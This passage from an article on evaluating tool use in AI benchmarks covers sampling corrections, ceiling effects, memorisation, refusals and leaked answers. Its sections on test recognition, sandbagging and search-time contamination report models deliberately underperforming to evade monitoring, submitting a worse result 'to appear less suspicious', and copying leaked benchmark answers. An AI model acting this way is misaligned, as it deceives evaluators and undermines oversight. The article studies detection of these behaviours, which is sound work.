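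These methods are designed to give an estimate that is correct on average, however bad the predictions are. A tool-permitted run can be 15 points too high and still be usable, because the sample corrects the error. Bad predictions do make the estimate less precise, by an amount that depends on the correlation.

Evaluators can also improve the sample by matching its tool-permitted score to that of the full set. Because the tool-permitted run comes first, they can choose 140 tasks at random from the 1,400 that the model solved and 60 from the 600 that it failed, which gives the sample a score of exactly 70 percent. All three methods in the table then give the same answer, which is about as precise as the regression estimate. Mozer recommends sampling more heavily where the predictions are least reliable, but here the best split, about 151 solved tasks and 49 failed ones, would further reduce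 the standard error by less than 1 percent.

An evaluator who only wants to exclude copied answers could have someone read the transcripts of the 130 successes in the sample instead of doing an unassisted run. If 13 had copied a published solution, the best estimate would be that 140 of all 1,400 successes did so. The corrected score would be 63 percent, which is much higher than any estimate of the unassisted score.

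### A sample that isn't random

These corrections depend on the 200 tasks being a random sample. Suppose the evaluator instead chooses the tasks that are cheapest to grade, and all of them are short. Tools add 15 points on short tasks but 30 on long ones, and half of the benchmark is long. The true gap is therefore 22.5 points, and the model's score on the whole benchmark falls from 70 percent with tools to 47.5 percent without them. Using the sample's 15-point gap, the evaluator would estimate the score without tools at 55 percent, with an interval from about 49 to 61 that excludes the true score. Adding 200 more short tasks would narrow the interval but leave the estimate too high. Regression would fail too, because the sample has no results for long tasks without tools.

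Evaluators can easily end up in this position by accident. For instance, the examples a developer releases from a private benchmark may not be typical, because the developer may have chosen ones that are clear or easy to explain. Leaving out tasks on which the unassisted run crashed has a similar effect if long tasks crash more often. Mozer also points out that companies update their models without notice. If the unassisted runs come a month after the tool-permitted ones, the difference in scores may partly reflect a change in the model.

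Comparing the sample's tool-permitted score with the full benchmark's is a partial check on whether the sample is representative. If the benchmark score is 70 percent, a random sample of 200 tasks would be off by at least five points in either direction about one time in ten, so a sample score of 65 percent is unremarkable. A score of 50 percent would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong with the selection. But a sample can match the benchmark exactly on this score and still have the wrong gap. This would happen with the short tasks if the model did equally well on both kinds of task with tools.

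The average gap can be wrong for parts of the benchmark, even if it comes from a random sample. Suppose half of the tasks are calculations, on which tools add 25 points, and half are reading questions, on which they add 5. Subtracting 15 is right for the benchmark as a whole, but it leaves the calculation score 10 points too high and the reading score 10 points too low, so a comparison between the two types is wrong by 20 points. Mozer derives the same result for experiments that compare two groups of people, and shows that collecting more trusted labels doesn't reduce the error. Estimating a separate gap for each type of task, with enough sampled tasks of each, solves the problem.

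### Ceiling effects

A model that scores 95 percent without tools can gain at most five percentage points from them. Because of this ceiling effect, a small gap may mean that the tools help little or that the test has too few hard tasks to show how much they help.

The gap can even turn negative when a model scores high without tools, because it has few failures for tools to fix and many successes for them to undo. In the example, tools let the model solve 40 of the 100 tasks it failed without them but made it fail 10 of the 100 it had solved. Suppose the same rates hold on an easier set of 200 tasks, of which the model solves 180 without tools. With tools, it would solve 8 of the 20 tasks it had failed and fail 18 of the 180 it had solved, so its score would drop from 90 to 85 percent. The rates would probably change somewhat, since a model is less likely to fail by chance on very easy tasks.

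The highest achievable score may also be below 100 percent. If the answer key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, a model that scores 95 percent can gain only 2 more points.

### Points, log-odds and the share of the possible gain

Two common methods adjust a gap for the starting score. One divides the gap by the largest possible gain. Physics teachers use this measure, called the normalised gain or Hake's g, to compare classes that start a course at different levels. A rise from 50 to 65 percent is 15 of a possible 50 points, so the normalised gain is 30 percent.

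The other way to calculate the gap uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 50 percent the odds are 1, and at 65 percent they are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two odds, here 0.62. The same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near either end of the scale. A gain of 1 raises a score of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a score of 90 percent only to 96 percent. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls this "compression".

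The choice of measure can decide which model seems to benefit most from tools. These scores are invented:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 | 33% |
| B | 85% | 95% | 10 | 1.21 | 67% |
| C | 2% | 10% | 8 | 1.69 | 8% |

The three measures rank the models differently, and each ranking is valid. Model A gains the most points because tools give it the most extra solved tasks. Model B gains the largest share of what was possible because tools remove two thirds of its failures. Model C gains the most in log-odds because tools multiply its odds of success by more than five.

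Each adjustment has faults. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) argues that the normalised gain overcorrects for the ceiling and so favours classes with high starting scores. It recommends dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the students' scores, but a single model has no class of students from which to calculate one. Log-odds are unstable near 0 and 100 percent. If C's 2 percent is 4 tasks out of 200, one more lucky success without tools would reduce its gain from 1.69 to 1.47. At 0 percent, the measure is unusable. Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of Koplow and colleagues' hardest puzzles without tools, so its gain in log-odds is infinite.

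Researchers in other fields have faced the same difficulty. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* warns that when the proportion of correct answers changes more in one group than in another, using a different scale can make that difference disappear. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review for statisticians, calls such differences "removable". No change of scale can remove a difference in direction, so if tools raise one model's score and lower another's, all three measures will show this.

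They will also agree if one model starts lower than another and finishes higher. On any scale that keeps scores in order, a model that goes from 40 to 70 percent has gained more than one that goes from 50 to 65. Otherwise, it is worth calculating all three. In Pati and colleagues' test, Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained more from tools than GPT-5.5 on every measure: 52 points against 14, 2.35 against 0.74 in log-odds, and 64 percent of the possible gain against 42. Its larger gain was not just a result of its lower starting score.

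When the measures disagree, evaluators should choose based on the decision the result will inform. A company that wants to know how many more jobs a tool will complete needs points, measured on tasks about as hard as its own. Log-odds are usually better for comparing how strongly tools affect models of very different ability. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) gives theoretical reasons to expect effects measured as simple differences to vary more between groups than effects measured as odds ratios. If most of the models score near the maximum, harder tasks would help more than either adjustment. Whatever measure evaluators choose, they should also publish the four counts so that readers can calculate the others.

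## When the unassisted run is a poor baseline

Corrections based on paired runs rely on the unassisted score. But that score can be too high because the model remembers answers, or too low because it refuses or holds back. Even if the score is accurate, an evaluator may not be able to use it to work out how much of the tool-permitted score comes from the model's own ability.

### Answers the model already knows

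Suppose a model learned the answers to 30 of a search benchmark's 100 questions in training, and that searching would find 40 percent of the answers, whether or not the model already knew them. Without tools, the model scores 30. With search, it gets those 30 plus 40 percent of the other 70, for a total of 58. The gap is 28 points, but search would have added 40 if the model had memorized none of the answers. The gap understates search's contribution by 12 points because search would also have found 12 of the 30 memorized answers. Memory also raises the score with search to 18 points above the 40 that search alone would earn.

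*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) measured how many benchmark questions search agents can answer without searching. It tested six recent models, with all tools removed, on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA (general tasks for assistants with tools) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). A question counted as solved if at least one of a model's four attempts was right. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the share of questions solved averaged 38.9 percent and ranged from 20.4 percent to 62.0 percent, the score of Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5 percent of BrowseComp.

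A user who asks once would see lower figures. The models solved an average of 38.9 percent of the questions within four attempts. Their success rate per attempt could be as low as 12 percent if all the questions were equally hard, or as high as 38.9 percent if the models solved the same questions every time.

These scores also don't prove that the models had memorised the benchmarks. As Fan and colleagues point out, a model with broad general knowledge can answer questions it has never seen. Humanity's Last Exam mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, so the 50.2 percent that Seed 2.0 scored on it without tools may reflect the abilities the benchmark is meant to measure. But BrowseComp tests search, so answers from memory inflate its scores regardless of how the model learned them.

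### Questions about recent facts

The most direct check for memory is to ask about events after the model's training. Fan and colleagues wrote 335 such questions for a new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. They took events from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and left out the famous ones. Reviewers then looked for older pages with the same facts, and dropped a question if such pages could replace all its recent sources. They also dropped any question that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes. In one question, the task is to name an art film about diaspora made by two companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method.

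Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0 and 43.2 percent per attempt, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues describe this as a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores they list give drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop, and ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the recent questions.

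The new questions might have been harder. To check, Fan and colleagues asked a separate group of people to solve questions from both benchmarks using web search, and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence for models, because the models all relied on one search service, which may cover obscure recent pages poorly.

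A similar check by OpenAI is harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0 percent. But OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the 61-point drop can't be attributed to memory alone.

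Recent questions don't always reduce the unassisted score to almost nothing. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses AI agents to generate questions about new facts, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese, so the questions are easy to replace. Leading models scored under 50 percent on them with web tools and under 11 percent without. Some answers are probably guessable. One sample question from LiveBrowseComp asks in which year a certain software flaw occurred, and a model that always guessed a recent year would sometimes be right. Recent questions also go out of date. LiveBrowseComp appeared in May 2026, so models trained since then may have learned some of its answers.

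### Rewording and screening old questions

Evaluators who can't produce new questions can reword old ones. If a model has memorised a question's exact wording along with the answer, a paraphrase may lower its score. But paraphrasing can also lower scores for other reasons. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) neutrally reworded questions that test whether a model can tell if its developers are overseeing it. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models and rose for some others.

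Rewording some recent questions as well would give a comparison, because the model can't have memorised those. If rewording lowers the score by 12 points on old questions and 5 on recent ones, memory of the wording may explain about 7 points. Rewording can't detect whether a model has learned the underlying fact, because the model can still use that fact however the question is worded.

Another option is to remove the questions that models can answer without help, but this can make the baseline too low. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning over long case files, gave 1,604 candidate questions to three models without the files and flagged those that at least two models got right. *RECON* acknowledges that the same models' scores without the files on the final 1,414 questions are therefore biased downwards "by construction". It also told the models to abstain when they weren't confident,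 which probably lowered the scores further.

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and no chance on another 60. It gets 20 right, and the evaluator removes those questions. Its recorded score on the remaining 80 is zero, but on a new attempt it would get about 10 right. Evaluators should therefore run the model again without search after screening. Even then, the gap between scores with and without search applies only to questions chosen because models tended to fail them, and search may help more on those than on the original set.

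### Help that doesn't simply add to ability

In most of the tests by Fan and colleagues, the gap was smaller on recent questions. The example with 100 questions would lead us to expect a wider gap, because memory made the gap too small there. GLM 5.1 averaged 68.0 percent on BrowseComp with search. Without tools, it solved 23.3 percent of BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, within four attempts, so its average per attempt was at most 23.3 percent. Its gap on the older questions was therefore at least about 45 points, compared with at most 33.9 points on the recent ones. The same calculation shows a smaller gap on recent questions for four of the other five models with the necessary figures, though the difference was slight for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

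If the recent questions were no harder to research, the example's assumption that a model searches equally well whatever it knows must be wrong. A model can use what it knows to decide what to look for. Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from pages it had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

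Fan and colleagues conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it. A large share of self-generated queries isn't necessarily a fault, since good human researchers also follow hunches. But it does suggest that agents combine memory and search, which makes it hard to credit an answer to one or the other.

#### Search with the evidence removed

Fan and colleagues also removed from the BrowseComp-Plus library every document that supported a correct answer. The search tool still worked, but it could return only irrelevant documents and others that looked relevant but didn't help. The models scored far lower than they did without tools. If help simply added to ability, useless search would have left their scores about the same. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved within four attempts and the share of its no-tools score that it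 lost.

| Model | No tools | Search without the evidence | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 69% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 60% |
| Average score | 26.1 | 6.2 | 76% |

Some of this drop may be due to the instructions. Without tools, the models had to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. With search, the standard instructions were to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed these instructions and found no support might have withheld a correct guess and been marked wrong. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation, though using the same instruction about guessing in both runs would be a simple test. Many users would prefer an agent that reports it found nothing to one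 that guesses, so not all of the lost points represent worse behaviour.

#### What the gap still means

When allowed to search, many of these models abandoned answers they would have got right without tools. Their tool-permitted scores are therefore not simply their own ability plus the help they received.

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 without tools, 10 with search that can't reach the evidence, and 70 with normal search. Being allowed to search raises its score by 40 points, and having the evidence available while searching raises it by 60. Both effects are real, but neither shows that 30 of the 70 correct answers came from the model and 40 from search. The number of questions it solves only with normal search could be anywhere from 40, if it still solves all 30 that it solved without tools, to 70, if it solves none of them. Comparing the no-tools and normal-search runs question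 by question gives the actual number. But even when the model is right in both runs, it may have relied on memory in one and on a web page in the other.

A company can still use the gap to see what it would gain by giving this model this search tool with these instructions, but an examiner can't use it to determine how much of the work is the model's own.

A useful check is to remove the supporting documents and let the model search anyway. If it then scores about the same as it does without tools, search is probably not making it abandon many correct answers. This check requires a fixed library in which someone has labelled the supporting documents, so evaluators can't run it on the live web. It also doesn't show what happens when search finds only part of the evidence, which is common in practice.

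### When a model can do more than its score shows

An unassisted score that is too low makes the gain from tools look too large, and a single setting may be the cause. When Fan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro without tools, they switched off its thinking mode. It solved 20.4 percent of BrowseComp and gained 49.4 points from search, while MiniMax M2.5 started at 44.5 percent and gained 28.5. With search, the two models finished only about three points apart. Switching thinking off may have made the gain look larger, as with Claude 4.6 Sonnet in Pati and colleagues' test. Forbidding tools to a model trained to use them can have a similar effect, and may have done so for DeepEyesV2. A second unassisted run with the most favourable settings can test the baseline. A higher score would show that the first baseline was too low, though some other setting might still have helped even if the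 score doesn't rise.

#### Refusals

Refusals can distort the gap too. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its comparisons on three science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions without tools and 4 with them, and gets half of the rest right in both runs. Its score rises from 40 to 48, although the tools haven't improved its answers.

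Evaluators can check for this by calculating the gap only on questions the model answered in both runs, but those questions may not be typical, since models tend to refuse the most sensitive ones. A more cautious approach is to work out how far the refusals could change the result. Depending on whether the model could have correctly answered none or all of the questions it refused, its true score could be anywhere from 40 to 60 without tools and from 48 to 52 with them. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from −12 to +12 points.

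#### Recognising a test

Models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank them correctly between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily change its score.

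Both paired runs are tests, so recognising a test distorts the gap only if it affects the model more in one run than in the other. This could happen because a run that allows tools may be easier to recognise as a test than an unassisted one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Needham and colleagues in which the best result for recognising tests was 95 percent on transcripts of agents using tools and 83 percent on all transcripts together.

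The evidence that recognising a test changes models' willingness to help is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they can do. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models and found that telling them a grader would assess the response lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Telling them the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points, so the effect wasn't specific to grading. On a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, either statement could lower the score by causing refusals. Evaluators should therefore mention testing in both runs or in neither, although identical wording won't help if the tools themselves reveal the test.

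#### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that it does so unprompted. A model can also deliberately lower its score when tools are allowed. *Overview*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the AI used leaked answers to build unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious".

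Searching transcripts for signs of sandbagging is easy but unreliable. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and two partly trained versions of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this method depends on the model revealing its plans in its visible reasoning.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) give some support to this objection in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They found that internal activity in six open models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model had recognised a test. The internal signal also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. A transcript without such signs therefore can't rule out recognition, though recognition alone doesn't mean the model held back.

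Another check is to look for scores well below chance, as clinical psychologists do with patients who may be exaggerating memory problems. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows none of the answers should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 15 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 100 tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always chooses B gets 25 percent, the same score expected from guessing. The check would also miss a model that lowers its score from 80 to 60 percent, because 60 is still far above chance.

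A very low score may also be unintentional. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared models' scores under ordinary prompts and under prompts meant to make them underperform. Its final comparison leaves out a model that scored 0 percent in two trial tests, because the model seemed to be failing to produce valid answers rather than underperforming on purpose.

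A more promising check is to train the model a small amount and then repeat the unassisted run. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Changing the prompt did not reliably restore the underperforming models' scores, but training them on one correct demonstration of the task consistently did. An evaluator who tries this should also repeat the tool-permitted run with the retrained model, because the training may raise that score too.

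A model's score may rise after training only because the demonstration made the expected answer format clearer, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was holding back. An unchanged score doesn't rule it out either, because a model that learned to underperform during ordinary training might be harder to correct than the researchers' models, which they had made to underperform. Outside evaluators often can't retrain a company's model, so they have to rely on the company to run this check.

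## When search finds the answer itself

The score gap combines two different kinds of help from a search tool. A model may find facts and reason from them to an answer, or it may find the test question online with the answer beside it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as a search turning up a page that contains clues to an answer because the page derives from the test itself. Unlike memorised answers, this contamination can affect a model that never saw the question in training.

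Researchers tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They called a question contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing website. This happened on about 3.4 percent of HLE questions, 1 percent of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4 percent of attempts at GPQA questions. In one HLE transcript, the agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer.

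When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. For one agent, 84 of the 2,500 HLE questions were contaminated, and 15 percent of 84 is about 13 questions, so the leaks added about half a point to its score on the whole benchmark. The same drop on SimpleQA's contaminated questions would lower the overall score by less than 0.2 points.

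The same calculation works for any source of leaks:

points added by leaks = share of questions with a leak × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it on the same questions)

CAISI's *Background*, part of its 2025 write-up on cheating in evaluations, reports that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15 percent but omits that this applied only to the contaminated questions. An evaluator who deducted 15 points from an overall HLE score would overcorrect about thirtyfold.

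Half a point is also well within HLE's margin of error, which was ±1.7 points for the top model on the August 2025 leaderboard. But this error always pushes the score up, and the half point covers only one website. Han and colleagues' detector flagged Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on blogs, in papers and on other sites.

### What counts as a leak

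CAISI's broader term, solution contamination, covers any information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real setting the test imitates. It therefore includes the newer code that agents looked up during SWE-bench Verified, although that code isn't a copy of the test.

Agents can also find answers without web search. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to one cybersecurity task in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach.

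### Three grades of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks across the whole web and sorted them into three grades by how much they reveal. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are open to inspection, and ran it on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Grade | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
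|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that seems to lead to a benchmark or exam site | Match its web address against a list of sites and keywords |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Measure the longest stretch of text that the page and question share, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | Have another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page |

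The metadata check is very loose. Its keywords include "test", "quiz" and "question", so a page about blood tests could trigger it. It flagged almost half of the HLE questions and three quarters of those in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

The answer check is much stricter. The page must contain long verbatim passages from the question and state the correct answer alongside them. A similar case about a patient of a different age doesn't count. Human reviewers agreed with about 95 percent of the leaks the check detected in MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. On part of another benchmark, Medbullets, the check found 83 percent of the leaks that people found, with no false alarms. The 83 percent figure is based on at most a dozen leaks, so it's uncertain how many the check misses.

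The table gives the agent's scores with search off and on. The last column shows how many points the detected answer leaks would have added if the agent would have got every affected question wrong without them.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gap in points | Questions with answer leaks | Most the leaks could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 34 of 1,273 | 2.6 |
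| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 42 of 544 | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 507 of 2,089 | 23.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.4% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 23 of 2,450 | 0.7 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 3 of 149 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 9 of 298 | 2.7 |

Detected leaks can explain almost none of the gap on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions from 2025. But they could in principle explain all of the gap on MedMCQA, which came out in 2022 and has spread widely through exam-preparation sites.

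### The claim of four points

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent, a figure they attribute to HLE. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches the 4.0-point difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and its score on the 77 that showed no sign of metadata leakage (20.8 percent).

This subtraction compares different questions, which may not be equally hard, although Wang and colleagues assume they are. On MedMCQA, which has by far the most leaked answers, it gives −2.9 points, which would mean that leakage lowered the score. More likely, the agent searched longer on hard questions and so had more chances to come across a suspicious address. On MedXpertQA, the subtraction gives 3.0 points, although the detected answer leaks could have added at most 0.7.

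Han and colleagues' results on GPQA suggest that comparing leaked questions with the rest can also hide the effect of leaks. Their agents were no more accurate on questions for which they had found the dataset than on the others. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell.

The HLE samples are also small. The agent got 21 of the 72 flagged questions right and 16 of the other 77. The difference is 8.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

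The strongest evidence against the claim is that the agent found leaked answers to only three of 149 HLE questions, or 2.0 points. Adding 4 points would have taken six leaked answers. Even 2.0 is probably a little too high, because the agent might have solved one of the three anyway. It scored 15 percent without search and 23 percent with search on questions without leaked answers. If its chance of solving each of the three was in that range, the leaks added 1.5 to 1.7 points.

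Leaks that the detector missed could raise this figure. The milder grades of leak probably add little, since seeing a benchmark's name in a search result doesn't supply an answer. For three questions, the agent found the wording but not the answer, and it got all three wrong. Detected leaks therefore explain at most about a fifth of the 9.4-point gap on HLE.

### Dividing the gap on MedMCQA

MedMCQA has enough leaks for a more useful estimate. The agent found the answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions and got 481 of them right, or 95 percent. To calculate how many points the leaks added, we need to know how many of the 507 it would have got right if it could have searched without finding the answers. Two assumptions give different results:

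| Assumed score on the 507 questions without the leaks | Why it might be right | Points added by leaks | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.7% | The agent's score with search on questions without detected answer leaks | 2.5 | 17% |
| 72.5% | The agent's score on the whole benchmark without search | 5.4 | 37% |

In the first case, the agent would have got about 429 of the questions right without the leaks, so the leaks supplied 52 correct answers. In the second, it would have got 367 right, and the leaks supplied 114. Most of the gap would then come from useful research, after subtracting any answers that search made worse.

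Both assumptions could be too generous. The agent scored only 61.7 percent on the 115 questions for which it found the question's wording online but not the answer. If the leaked questions were as hard as these, the leaks added 8.0 points, or slightly more than half of the gap. These 115 questions may be a better match for the leaked ones because they too have copies online, but they may be a worse match if the agent kept searching because it was stuck.

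Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answers just before and just after it found a leak, which at least keeps the question the same. On MedMCQA, 19 percent were right before and 79 percent after. But they counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet answered, as will often happen partway through a search. With this 60-point rise, the formula would attribute 14.6 points to leaks, almost the whole gap, which is surely too much.

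After the leak, the figure is 79 percent rather than 95, partly because websites sometimes list the options in a different order. An agent that copies "C" from such a page gets the question wrong and may need another turn or two to detect the error.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent without search on all 2,089 questions and released their results, so someone could count how many of these 507 it solved unaided. That count would replace the 72.5 percent with the right figure for these questions. It wouldn't show how many the agent could have solved through legitimate searching, so an evaluator would also have to rerun the questions with search on and the leaking pages blocked.

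### Many exposed answers and a small gap

Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages containing both the question and its correct answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Yet search seems to have contributed very little to its score, which was 99 percent with search and 97 percent without.

This is a ceiling effect, because Gemini missed only three questions without search. It may have done so well partly because it remembered answers from a benchmark that has been public since 2020. Up to 60 of the 99 correct answers may have involved copying, though opening a page doesn't prove that the model copied from it.

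So an evaluator can't infer from the two-point gap that search would add equally little on harder questions. Suppose another model has the same search habits but knows only half the answers, and copies whatever it finds. If leaks are equally common on the questions it knows and those it doesn't, they would add 60 percent of the missing 50 points, or 30 points. Evaluators should report both the gap and how often the model encountered an answer.

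Other agents came across far fewer answers on the same 100 questions. Step Deep Research came across the answers to 9 percent of them, and scored 93 percent with search and 92 percent without. Valyu, whose search tool seems to draw on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, came across none. So a leakage rate measured with one search tool doesn't reliably predict the rate with another. Han and colleagues also found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in 2025, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

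### Blocking websites

The simplest remedy is to stop the search tool from returning pages known to contain answers. Hugging Face is an easy site to block because it holds little that would legitimately help answer a science question. But Han and colleagues found that blocking it lowered overall scores on HLE and SimpleQA much less than switching off search did. The remaining gap may come from useful research, but some of it may come from copies of the answers on other sites.

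They also tried excluding every page published after the benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell below those with ordinary search but stayed well above those without search. This filter removes copies of the benchmark on any site, but it can also remove useful new pages and may miss pages without a recorded date. On GPQA, none of these restrictions made much difference, because the agents could answer most of the questions without search.

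Benchmark developers have their own defences. Some require users to register before downloading the questions, and many add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers find the file and leave it out of training data. Other people can easily undo these defences. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded open copies of restricted benchmarks, sometimes with the canary string removed.

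An evaluator can instead block everything except an approved list of sites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI chose its rules after looking at how agents had used the internet. Most had installed software, but in cybersecurity tasks some had also consulted manuals or a public database of factorised numbers. CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline and to let agents in cybersecurity tests install software and visit selected sites.

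### Reviewing transcripts

Transcript review can catch leaks that nobody thought to block. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving several reviewer models the transcript, the task's score, its intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples. Each reviewer points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case as detected if the average rating is at least 5. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

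Without the intended solution, the reviewers often mistook an ordinary solution for an improper one, particularly in capture-the-flag challenges, where the agent has to find a secret string that could be hidden almost anywhere. CAISI also found it useful to start with reviewers that flag too much and narrow the rules later, since people can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that the reviewers miss.

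Successful solution contamination was rare in CAISI's older tests. NIST puts it at 0.3 percent of transcripts on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and 0.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and calls both figures lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the reviewers found two cases in about 2,500 attempts by five models, and both involved OpenAI's o3. For o3 alone, that is two out of 498 tasks, or 0.4 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3 for the other. A correction based on the average across models would therefore be too small for the models that found answers and too large for the rest.

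Review adds to the cost of testing. Wang and colleagues spent $384 running Tongyi Deep Research and another $221 on the model that checked for leaks. Many commercial agents also show only their final report and the pages they visited, so outsiders can't review the rest. This is why the researchers had to check Gemini's sources by hand.

#### What to do with a flagged answer

When reviewers find a copied answer, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a rare direct test. An improved detection system flagged 11 answers, out of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, that a team of agents had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

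The other options would have given slightly different results:

| Treatment of the 11 answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 86.81% |
| Remove the questions from the test | 86.69% |
| Rerun them with the leaks blocked | 86.57% |
| Count them all as wrong | 85.94% |

The choice hardly matters with 11 leaks, but it would matter a lot on MedMCQA. Counting all 481 leaked successes as wrong would lower the score with search from 87 percent to about 64, below the 72.5 percent the agent got without search. Removing the 507 questions would give 84.7 percent, but on a different and perhaps easier test.

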